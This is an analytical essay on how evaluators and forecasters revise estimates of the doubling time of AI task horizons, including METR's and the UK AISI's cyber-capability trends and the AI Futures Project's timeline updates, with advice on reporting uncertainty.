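The 5.9-month figure is a reasonable description of the whole six years, but it is a mistake to use it as an estimate of the current pace. If AI progress slowed, the same mistake would produce a run of *downward* revisions to the growth rate.

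### A window chosen because it is steep

The short window reacts quickly, but it is very noisy. With the same models and scatter, a trend line fitted to 12 months of data has a standard error of 0.68 doublings a year. If the true doubling time is four months, 95% of estimates would fall between 2.8 and 7.2 months.

With that much noise, a forecaster can easily find a steep stretch. Suppose the pace has been constant at seven months per doubling for five years, and the forecaster fits a separate line to each year and reports the steepest. The highest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, so the reported rate would be about 2.5 doublings a year, a doubling time of 4.8 months. Later data will tend to lower that estimate, so this fault produces a predictable apparent slowdown.

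In practice, people choose among start dates for a trend line that ends today. The possible lines share most of their recent models, which makes the bias smaller but harder to notice. In January, METR published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for three different start dates. A reader who quotes only the 89 days because it is the most striking is choosing a start date by its result.

If a forecaster refits her trend whenever a model beats it but leaves it alone after a disappointing release, her published estimates will keep rising. Refitting on a fixed schedule removes this bias.

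### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has revised its trend more sharply than most evaluators. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, a figure it published in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. The estimated growth rate had risen 70%, from 1.5 doublings a year to 2.55. Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then scored well above both trends.

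AISI gives the details in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. Like METR, AISI then fits an exponential curve to the most capable models of their time.

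Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. This cap keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

But the cap holds back some models more than others. Older models usually got stuck early, so a larger budget hardly helped them. Since November 2025, according to AISI, recent models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The capped trend therefore probably understates how fast AI is improving when cost is no obstacle. A forecaster who is concerned about a well-funded attacker should use a higher growth rate than AISI's without waiting for AISI to change its method. If she only wants to predict AISI's next capped figure, she shouldn't make this adjustment.

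Evaluators also tend to find more ability the longer they work with a model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model has to break into). If the first test used an early version of a model or simple software around it, that is a reason to expect the model's score to rise later.

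### Why 8 months became 4.7

AISI based its 4.7-month estimate on data starting in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Its May post doesn't say whether the November estimate used the same starting point, and the starting point makes a large difference. The table shows three ways the estimate could fall from 8 months to 4.7, assuming models come out at regular intervals. Its numbers are illustrative, not AISI's data.

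| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The November line began in early 2023 and the February line in late 2024 | Horizons doubled every 11 months until late 2024 and every 4.7 months after that |
| Both lines began in late 2024, and progress sped up after November 2025 | Horizons doubled about once a month from November to February |
| Both lines began in late 2024, and there was a one-off jump after November 2025 | Models after November were 2.6 times above the old line |

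In the first row, the November line was wrong because it averaged a slow period with a fast one. AISI had stopped doing this by February, and nothing unusual happened in between. This seems the most natural explanation, partly because AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons over roughly the same period, excluding Mythos Preview. The second row requires an implausible pace.

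The third is harder to dismiss. AISI checked how much its result depended on any single model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If one outstanding model had caused the whole change, removing it should have brought the estimate back towards 8 months. Several strong models together could still have caused it. Leaving out one model at a time also can't reveal an error that affects them all, such as a wrong estimate of how long the longest tasks take humans, so the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is not a confidence interval.

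AISI could tell these explanations apart by fitting a line that starts in late 2024, using only the models it had in November. A result near 4.7 months would mean the starting date caused the revision, while a result near 8 months would mean the later models did.

The record is also too short to show that AISI has made a systematic error. It contains one revision and two later results, and all three would point the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

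### A jump or a new trend

AISI declined to draw a new trend through Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It wrote in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

The test was almost too easy to show the difference. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, a doubling time of 4.7 months predicts a horizon of about 39 minutes six months later, and a doubling time of 8 months predicts 27 minutes. Mythos Preview instead succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

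Six tasks are very few, even with a perfect score. A model that could solve only 61% of all possible tasks of this kind would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. Repeated attempts at the same tasks add little evidence, and AISI has few human timings for these six. The results are strong evidence that both models were above the old trends, but they provide little information about how far above.

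AISI reasonably did not name a new doubling time, since it was reporting a measurement and describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a law, but a forecaster still needs one. Suppose she gives equal chances to an isolated jump, after which growth returns to 2.55 doublings a year (one every 4.7 months), and to a new trend of 4 doublings a year. Her mean rate is then 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 3.7 months. If she stays at 4.7 months until AISI publishes a shorter doubling time, she is delaying a revision she can already predict.

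In December 2026 AISI's language became firmer. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities" would slow. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

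These results make it less likely that progress stopped after the spring, but they are weak evidence about its speed. A single hard test shows that models have passed a certain level, which they would eventually do whether the doubling time was 4.7 months or three. The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in the time-horizon tests, so the result can't be added to that series.

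## How AI forecasters have revised their dates

The date at which AI should reach a given milestone depends on the estimated doubling time. If the milestone is a time horizon H and today's horizon is h, AI needs n = log₂(H/h) more doublings, and the wait is n times the doubling time. Cutting the estimate from seven months to four therefore brings the date forward by 3n months. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

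| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months | Date at 4 months | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 | 11 |
| One year | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 | 22 |
| Three years | 9.0 | April 2031 | February 2029 | 27 |
| 125 years | 14.4 | June 2034 | November 2030 | 43 |

Two forecasters who agree about the trend can still give dates years apart because they are forecasting different targets. The shape of the curve also affects how far a revision moves the date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same revision brings the one-year horizon forward by 16 months instead of 22.

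### The AI Futures Project from 2025 to April 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published an unusually detailed record of its revisions. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (runaway progress once AI improves itself) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely single year.

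The forecast dates kept getting later during 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company with more conservative estimates, describes three of the scenario's forecasters moving towards its position. Much of the change came from the project's assumptions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Eli Lifland's median moved only from 2030 to early 2032, for slightly different milestones. He had already added time to the old model's estimate of December 2028 to allow for its unknown faults.

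Some forecasters also moved their dates later because of new evidence. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. This steady progress arguably made automation by 2033 more likely, since it strengthened the case for extrapolating METR's trend.

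In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Lifland chose 4.5) and the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. The table shows how much each change shortens the wait, assuming an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026.

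| Inputs | Wait if doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, three-year target | 69 months | 40 months |
| 4 months, three-year target | 50 months | 29 months |
| 4 months, one-year target | 44 months | 27 months |

The project's model is more complicated than the calculation in either column, but the right-hand column gives 27 months from February 2026, or May 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's new date. In both columns, the doubling time accounts for most of the change.

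The project attributes the shorter doubling time to METR's new task suite, new AI models that stayed on the fast trend, and further analysis of existing data. The new suite alone had cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, so the suite, rather than new models, could explain most of Kokotajlo's change.

He lowered the target because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This makes sense if the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested. But if he was impressed by the long horizon itself, he counted the same evidence twice, because his estimate of the doubling time already included it.

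### The August and November updates

By August the project had become less comfortable using time horizons, partly because nobody knows whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up that company's programmers.

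The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that today's uplift is 2, that its doubling time is five months and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Today's uplift is the least certain input. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The date moves to spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04 and to September 2027 if it is 4.

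The new medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the three methods agreed. But he had chosen the inputs to all of them, and the team acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The AI Futures Project also clarified its question in August, so its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of the team had already assumed this, so it is unclear how much the clarification moved the dates.

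The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. They revised their forecast mainly because METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The team calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of an AI speedup that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three.

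| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

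Kokotajlo's later forecast of "2027" is for a harder milestone than his earlier forecast of November 2027. He had previously expected the harder milestone about a year after the easier one, so he revised his timeline by more than the similar dates suggest.

New data drove this revision more than it drove the earlier ones. In one method, the team kept the August model and its assumptions but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

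Keeping the old assumptions is risky when the result was so unlikely under them. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 30% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. Observing that speed-up would raise the probability that the model is badly wrong to 45%. The few simulations that pass the filter may then be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion.

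The filter also relies on METR's central estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, it contributed a factor of 1.24, which would have been much less surprising.

### What the forecasting panels got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects predictions from a much wider group. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. The institute asks about measurable results at fixed dates so that it can later score the answers.

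The experts' median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours about two weeks later, roughly seven months earlier than the experts forecast. FRI found that experts had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks.

Forecasters in earlier tournaments also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. Forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

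Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, scored his own forecasts alongside the panel's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he reports that he predicted AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

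These mistakes have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the fast trend continued, and his forecasts for many benchmarks were too low at once.

Not every forecast was too cautious. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, though the result could still fall within his interval. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The AI Futures Project's August review found that *AI 2027* had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI is therefore strongest for benchmarks and revenue.

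### When the median moves later

Forecast dates sometimes get later. In August 2025, the median date that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave for the first "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, while AI was beating most benchmark forecasts.

A forecast date can slip because time passes without the event happening. Suppose the chance of weakly general AI arriving is the same every month. A median 20 months away then implies a 32% chance that it arrives within 11 months. If it hasn't arrived by then, the median is still 20 months away, which in July 2026 meant March 2028. On this assumption, the fact that the event had not yet happened is enough to explain 11 months of the 16-month slip.

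The other five months might reflect doubts about AI, a change in who was answering, or the details of the question. The question requires a single system to pass a set of tests that includes a form of the Turing test and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little commercial reason to build a system that passes all of them, so the forecast date can move later even while AI research speeds up.

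Over a longer period, forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. But rewording a question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, so a 13-year shift is convincing only if the wording stays the same.

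### The dispute over late updating

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people who foresee being more worried when advanced AI arrives should be more worried now. He had noticed his own gut-level worry grow as real systems such as GPT-4 appeared, even when they were roughly what he had expected.

The rule that revisions should average zero sets a minimum for a forecaster's current probability that a milestone will arrive by a given date. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will soon see evidence that would make her 60% confident of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Her probability today must then be at least 30% (half of 60%), so 10% would be inconsistent.

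Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026) accused many forecasters of updating too late. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he couldn't see why people needed METR to confirm it. After the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Mowshowitz repeated that many of the updates looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He did not think the new dates were too late, and he worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

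The best defence is that METR's result surprised well-informed people. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that if METR is right, AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected. Mowshowitz himself notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Kokotajlo's large revision was also consistent with his earlier forecast. If he gave the evidence only a 4% chance of appearing, that possibility could add at most four percentage points to his forecast at the time, however much the evidence would change his mind if it appeared. That leaves open whether 4% was reasonable in August. Anthropic's risk report that month had put the speed-up from AI at less than double, which was consistent with 1.7, and its system cards had put the speed-up in overall progress at 1.7 before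 METR published.

A forecaster who had followed those reports closely would have had less to change in November. So Mowshowitz is probably right about part of the revision, although a project that publishes every few months will always release several smaller updates at once. The rest came from METR's independent judgement, its data on unreleased models and its estimate of AI's share. Because of Anthropic's redactions, nobody outside can say how large that part should be.

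Forecasters could settle more of these disputes by recording in advance how they would react to a result. METR (2025) tried this with FRI in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. In one question, participants estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If AI does match them by then, anyone can compare the participants' new forecasts with their earlier answers.

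### How much the record can show about bias

Since 2024, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later twice and then earlier three times. In three of the four pairs of successive revisions, both revisions went in the same direction. This is weak evidence that he updates too slowly, because revisions in random directions would produce at least three such pairs 31% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the revisions concern three different milestones.

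Lifland's revisions aren't fully independent evidence, because the two forecasters work together and use much of the same data. LEAP's forecasters were forecasting the same trend that METR measures, and the November revisions by Davidson and the AI Futures Project both followed from one report. If METR's estimate is too high, all of these dates could be too early.

The benchmark forecasts are better evidence of bias because we can compare them with actual results, which show that many forecasters underestimated how long the fast trend would last. Nobody can yet check the forecast dates for an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher this way.

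Even a well-documented bias in forecasts is hard for readers to correct for, because forecasters also learn from it and adjust. By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped forecasting a midpoint between the two trends, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. Anyone who now moves his dates earlier because of his past record would be correcting for the same bias twice.

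## Reporting a revised trend and its uncertainty

Someone who reads that the doubling time "has fallen from seven months to five" can't tell whether AI progress has sped up, the tests have changed or somebody has fixed a mistake. An evaluator can explain in a few lines which of these happened.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The quantity, kind of work and success rate | METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software |
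| The data window | METR's January doubling times ran from 196 days to 89, depending on the first year included |
| The old and new values | Readers need both on the same definition, preferably as growth rates too |
| The cause of the change | New models are news about AI, but a corrected script is not |
| The interval and what it omits | Most published intervals leave out errors in human task times |
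| The probability that the trend has accelerated | A new average can hide a disagreement between two explanations |
| What would change the answer | Readers can then check the estimate when the next result arrives |

AISI gives a good example of the first item. It explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given AISI's testing setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its suite. Each condition belongs in the sentence because changing it could change the number.

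Unrounded estimates can also suggest more precision than the data supports. METR published Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, then said in its January note on the method's limits that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. "About 5 hours, probably between 2 and 20" would have told readers the same thing without implying accuracy to the minute.

An interval can't show whether the success curve fits the data, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as suites gain longer tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix on such diagnostics. When an evaluator can't publish some of the evidence, it should at least list what is missing. METR did this in its Anthropic assessment, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

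### A model statement

The statement below uses the invented figures from the earlier worked example, in which the central estimate fell from 7 months to about 5. The details of the models and the suite are also invented.

> The length of software task that frontier models complete half the time is doubling about every 5 months (2.4 doublings a year, 95% interval 3.4 to 7.8 months). Our previous headline was 7 months (1.7 doublings a year). Both figures use version 2.0 of our task suite. The change comes mainly from eight models released over the past 14 months. We changed no tasks and corrected no earlier results. About a fifth of the change in the growth rate comes from including the 20% chance we already gave to a break in the trend, which the old headline left out. We now put the chance of a break at 44%. Our best estimate of the doubling time is 5.7 months without a break and 4.3 months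 with one. We have low confidence in the 44% because it depends on our initial 20% estimate. Starting at 5% would have given 14%, and starting at 50% would have given 76%. The interval does not cover errors in our estimates of how long tasks take people, and the result may not apply to work that a computer can't grade. Another independent measurement of 1.7 doublings a year would lower the chance of a break to about 23% and lengthen the doubling time to 5.7 months. A measurement of 3.5 would raise the chance to 79% and shorten the doubling time to 4.1 months. We will next update this estimate in three months.

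The remark about "a fifth" is easy to leave out. The seven-month figure described only the steady trend. Once the forecaster averaged in the 20% chance of a break, her estimate was already 6.4 months before any new data came in, so attributing the whole move from 7 to 5 months to the eight models would overstate how much they changed her estimate.

Few people will read all five paragraphs, so the evaluator should also write a one-sentence summary rather than leave it to others: "The doubling time is probably between 3.4 and 7.8 months, with a best estimate of 5 and a 44% chance that the pace has changed."

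### When the average describes neither scenario

The average is acceptable in the model statement because the two scenarios overlap so much that their combined distribution has a single peak, at about 5.5 months, with a long shoulder on the fast side.

Averages are more misleading when the scenarios are further apart. In the earlier example about AISI's cyber results, the forecaster gave equal chances to an isolated jump and a new trend, and her average rate was one doubling every 3.7 months. If she is fairly sure of the rate within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year, her distribution has two peaks with a dip between them. The average she would publish falls in that dip, and she gives only about a 3% chance that the true doubling time is within 0.2 months of it.

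| | Chance | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated jump | 50% | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| New trend | 50% | 3.0 months | 256-fold |
| Average rate | | 3.7 months | 94-fold |

A planner who prepares for the 94-fold growth implied by the average rate will be off by a factor of 2.7 in one direction or the other. The average growth is higher, at 145-fold, because the fast scenario raises the average more than the slow one lowers it.

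Two scenarios with probabilities avoid this, and they are easier to update. If the next few models fall back to the old slope, readers can see which scenario has lost support. The probabilities are essential because without them, an optimist and a pessimist can each cite the report for the scenario they already believed in.

### When to change the headline

Evaluators should adjust their private estimate a little after every independent result. Whether to change the published headline estimate each time is a separate decision, with decent arguments on both sides.

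Keeping the headline estimate steady protects readers from noise and mistakes. METR, for example, corrected its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after publishing the first figure. An evaluator who had announced a new doubling time with that first figure would soon have had to revise it. People also stop paying attention to a number that changes every month.

If an evaluator delays publishing a revised estimate, the public keeps using a figure the evaluator no longer believes. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber task length had fallen to 4.7 months by February, but AISI described that estimate as internal in its May post. Anyone still relying on the November estimate of 8 months would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, rather than the 5.9-fold implied by the newer estimate.

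A reasonable compromise is to publish each model's result as soon as it is ready but refit the trend only on fixed dates, with exceptions defined in advance. For example, the evaluator could promise an early revision whenever its working estimate leaves the middle 50% of the published distribution. With a headline of 7 months and the standard deviation from the worked example, that range is 6.1 to 8.3 months, so a move to 5 months would trigger an immediate revision. For smaller changes, the evaluator can keep the headline and add a line under it: "Results since this estimate have been above the trend, and our working figure is now 6.5 months."

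The fixed dates should apply only to the trend. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to repair broken tasks and check for cheating. A deadline for individual models would pressure staff to rush this work.

### Versions, old series and change logs

METR does most of the record-keeping well. It numbers its task suites, keeps the old series on the same page as the new one, publishes its data and analysis code, and maintains a dated list of updates. In early September 2026 the list had 17 entries going back to March 2025.

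But the version number doesn't always identify the analysis used. METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 when it corrected its analysis in March, so two estimates for Opus 4.6, 14.5 and 12 hours, have the same label. Separate version numbers for the tasks and the analysis, plus a date for the data, would distinguish them.

The list of updates also omits the most consequential change, the new task suite of January 2026, which raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by 26%, though the page links to a separate announcement. In the March entry, METR reports only that it corrected a regularization mistake that affected its measurements, without giving the size or direction of the effect. A more useful entry would let anyone who had used the old figures see whether the correction matters to them: "We corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowers recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changes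 older models' horizons little."

Old series are worth keeping even when they are wrong, because people need the figures as first published to test whether an evaluator's revisions are predictable and to score forecasts in the units the forecasters used.

### What real wordings commit their authors to

| Wording | What it commits to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: "unclear" whether there is a new, faster trend | Two models beat both earlier trends | The chance that the trend is new, and its rate |
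| METR: a horizon of "at least" 16 hours | The model reached the limit of what the suite can measure | How far above 16 hours it is, or whether it is above at all |
| METR: about twice the old pace, but 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise | A central estimate, for well-specified tasks | How likely the true value is to fall outside that range |
| Epoch AI: "we cannot pin down a precise growth rate" | Progress sped up on three measures out of four | Which curve is right, and so the current rate |

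AISI's "unclear" is honest, but it could mean a 20% or an 80% chance of a new trend. The post ends with a better claim, that the length of cyber tasks has been doubling "on the order of months, not years", which AISI can defend under either explanation. Putting the safest claim first and the least certain last would help readers tell how certain each claim is.

"At least" is the most misleading of the four, because most people will read it as a guarantee. METR's 95% interval for that model, Claude Mythos Preview, started at 8.5 hours. "Too high for our tasks to measure, and very probably above 8.5 hours" would have been more accurate.

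METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speed-up but did not say how likely the true value is to fall within it. The chance that the speed-up is below 1.5 depends on that probability. It is about 10% if the range is a 95% interval, 20% if it is an 80% interval, and 33% if it is a 50% interval. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the range as a "CI", or confidence interval, a term METR had used only for the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.8 that it calculated from benchmark scores.

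Epoch AI was justified in refusing to give a single current growth rate, since five curves had predicted later models about equally well. It could still have published the rate under each curve, which would have given forecasters something to work with.

### How qualifications disappear

METR wrote in its assessment that the benchmark scores implied Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". The Indian Express, Infobae and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, all repeated the idea. The phrase gives no range, although METR's own interval could easily be written as "one and a half to almost three years".

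The Associated Press story went further in its opening, which said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, a limit the story mentioned only later, and compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Rodriguez's heading, "AI is now building AI twice as fast", attributed the whole speed-up to AI, whereas METR thought AI had caused most of it. The range of 1.3 to 3 appeared further down.

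Lack of space doesn't explain this. Infobae gave both the range and the interval in an ordinary news story. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gave the estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 from alternative analyses, and the 1.4 from including other companies' models, in a newsletter item that takes two minutes to read.

Errors in news coverage are sometimes partly the fault of the original report. AISI's May post compared its cyber trend with METR's software results, which it said "imply" a doubling time of 4.2 months. Only a footnote explains that AISI calculated this figure itself, using an 80% success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* accurately quoted the doubts about a new trend from AISI's main text, but it attributed the 4.2 months to METR and left out the success rate.

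Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months, without mentioning that the doubling referred to the time horizon. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, doubling a two-hour horizon raises the success rate on half-hour tasks from 80% to 89%, which is a solid improvement but not twice as good. METR had warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation.

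### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators may fear that readers will dismiss an estimate with a wide interval. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments that tested this fear with 5,780 people in all, including a preregistered replication on a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, either alone or with the uncertainty expressed in numbers or words.

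In experiments, people who were shown the uncertainty in a figure noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This favours reporting a range, such as "3.4 to 7.8 months", over writing "there is some uncertainty about this estimate". The experiments concerned facts about the world, though, so they apply more directly to a measured doubling time than to a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone.

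Revising an estimate can also reduce trust in the evaluator. *When Evidence Changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) found that communicating uncertainty at the outset protected against a loss of trust when the evidence later changed. Evaluators who expect to revise a figure therefore have a self-interested reason to publish its uncertainty interval.

### Fan charts and calibrated words

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996. Bands of colour widen from the present, with the darkest in the middle, and the whole fan is meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. This makes it hard to mistake the central forecast for a certainty. But the Bank built its fans from a distribution with a single peak, though it can be skewed. If the forecast with an isolated jump and a new trend were drawn that way, it would be darkest at 3.7 months, where the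 forecaster thinks the truth is least likely to be.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He concluded that its fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He recommended dropping them and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. The case for scenarios is even stronger for AI trends, because the main uncertainty is often which of two explanations is true.

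The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, which the IPCC expresses in phrases with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree about it. The model statement uses this distinction when it gives a 44% chance of a break with low confidence. If the 44% were based on ten years of consistent data, one more reading would hardly change it.

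The IPCC's probability phrases work less well than its distinction. Budescu, Por and colleagues (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014) tested the phrases on samples from 24 countries. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning, so an evaluator who has a number should print it.

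### Preparing for the fast case

Many people who work on AI safety argue that planners should assume the fast scenario, because preparing too late could be far worse than preparing too early. This is often right as advice about decisions. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth taking whenever the chance of needing them exceeds 10%. In the model statement, even someone whose estimate of the chance of a break started at only 5% and rose to 14% should take them.

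The same reasoning applies when the loss grows with the size of the error. Suppose each unit by which a planner underestimates the growth rate does nine times as much harm as each unit by which she overestimates it. She then minimizes her average loss by planning for the 90th percentile of the growth rate, which in the model statement is a doubling time of 3.8 months.

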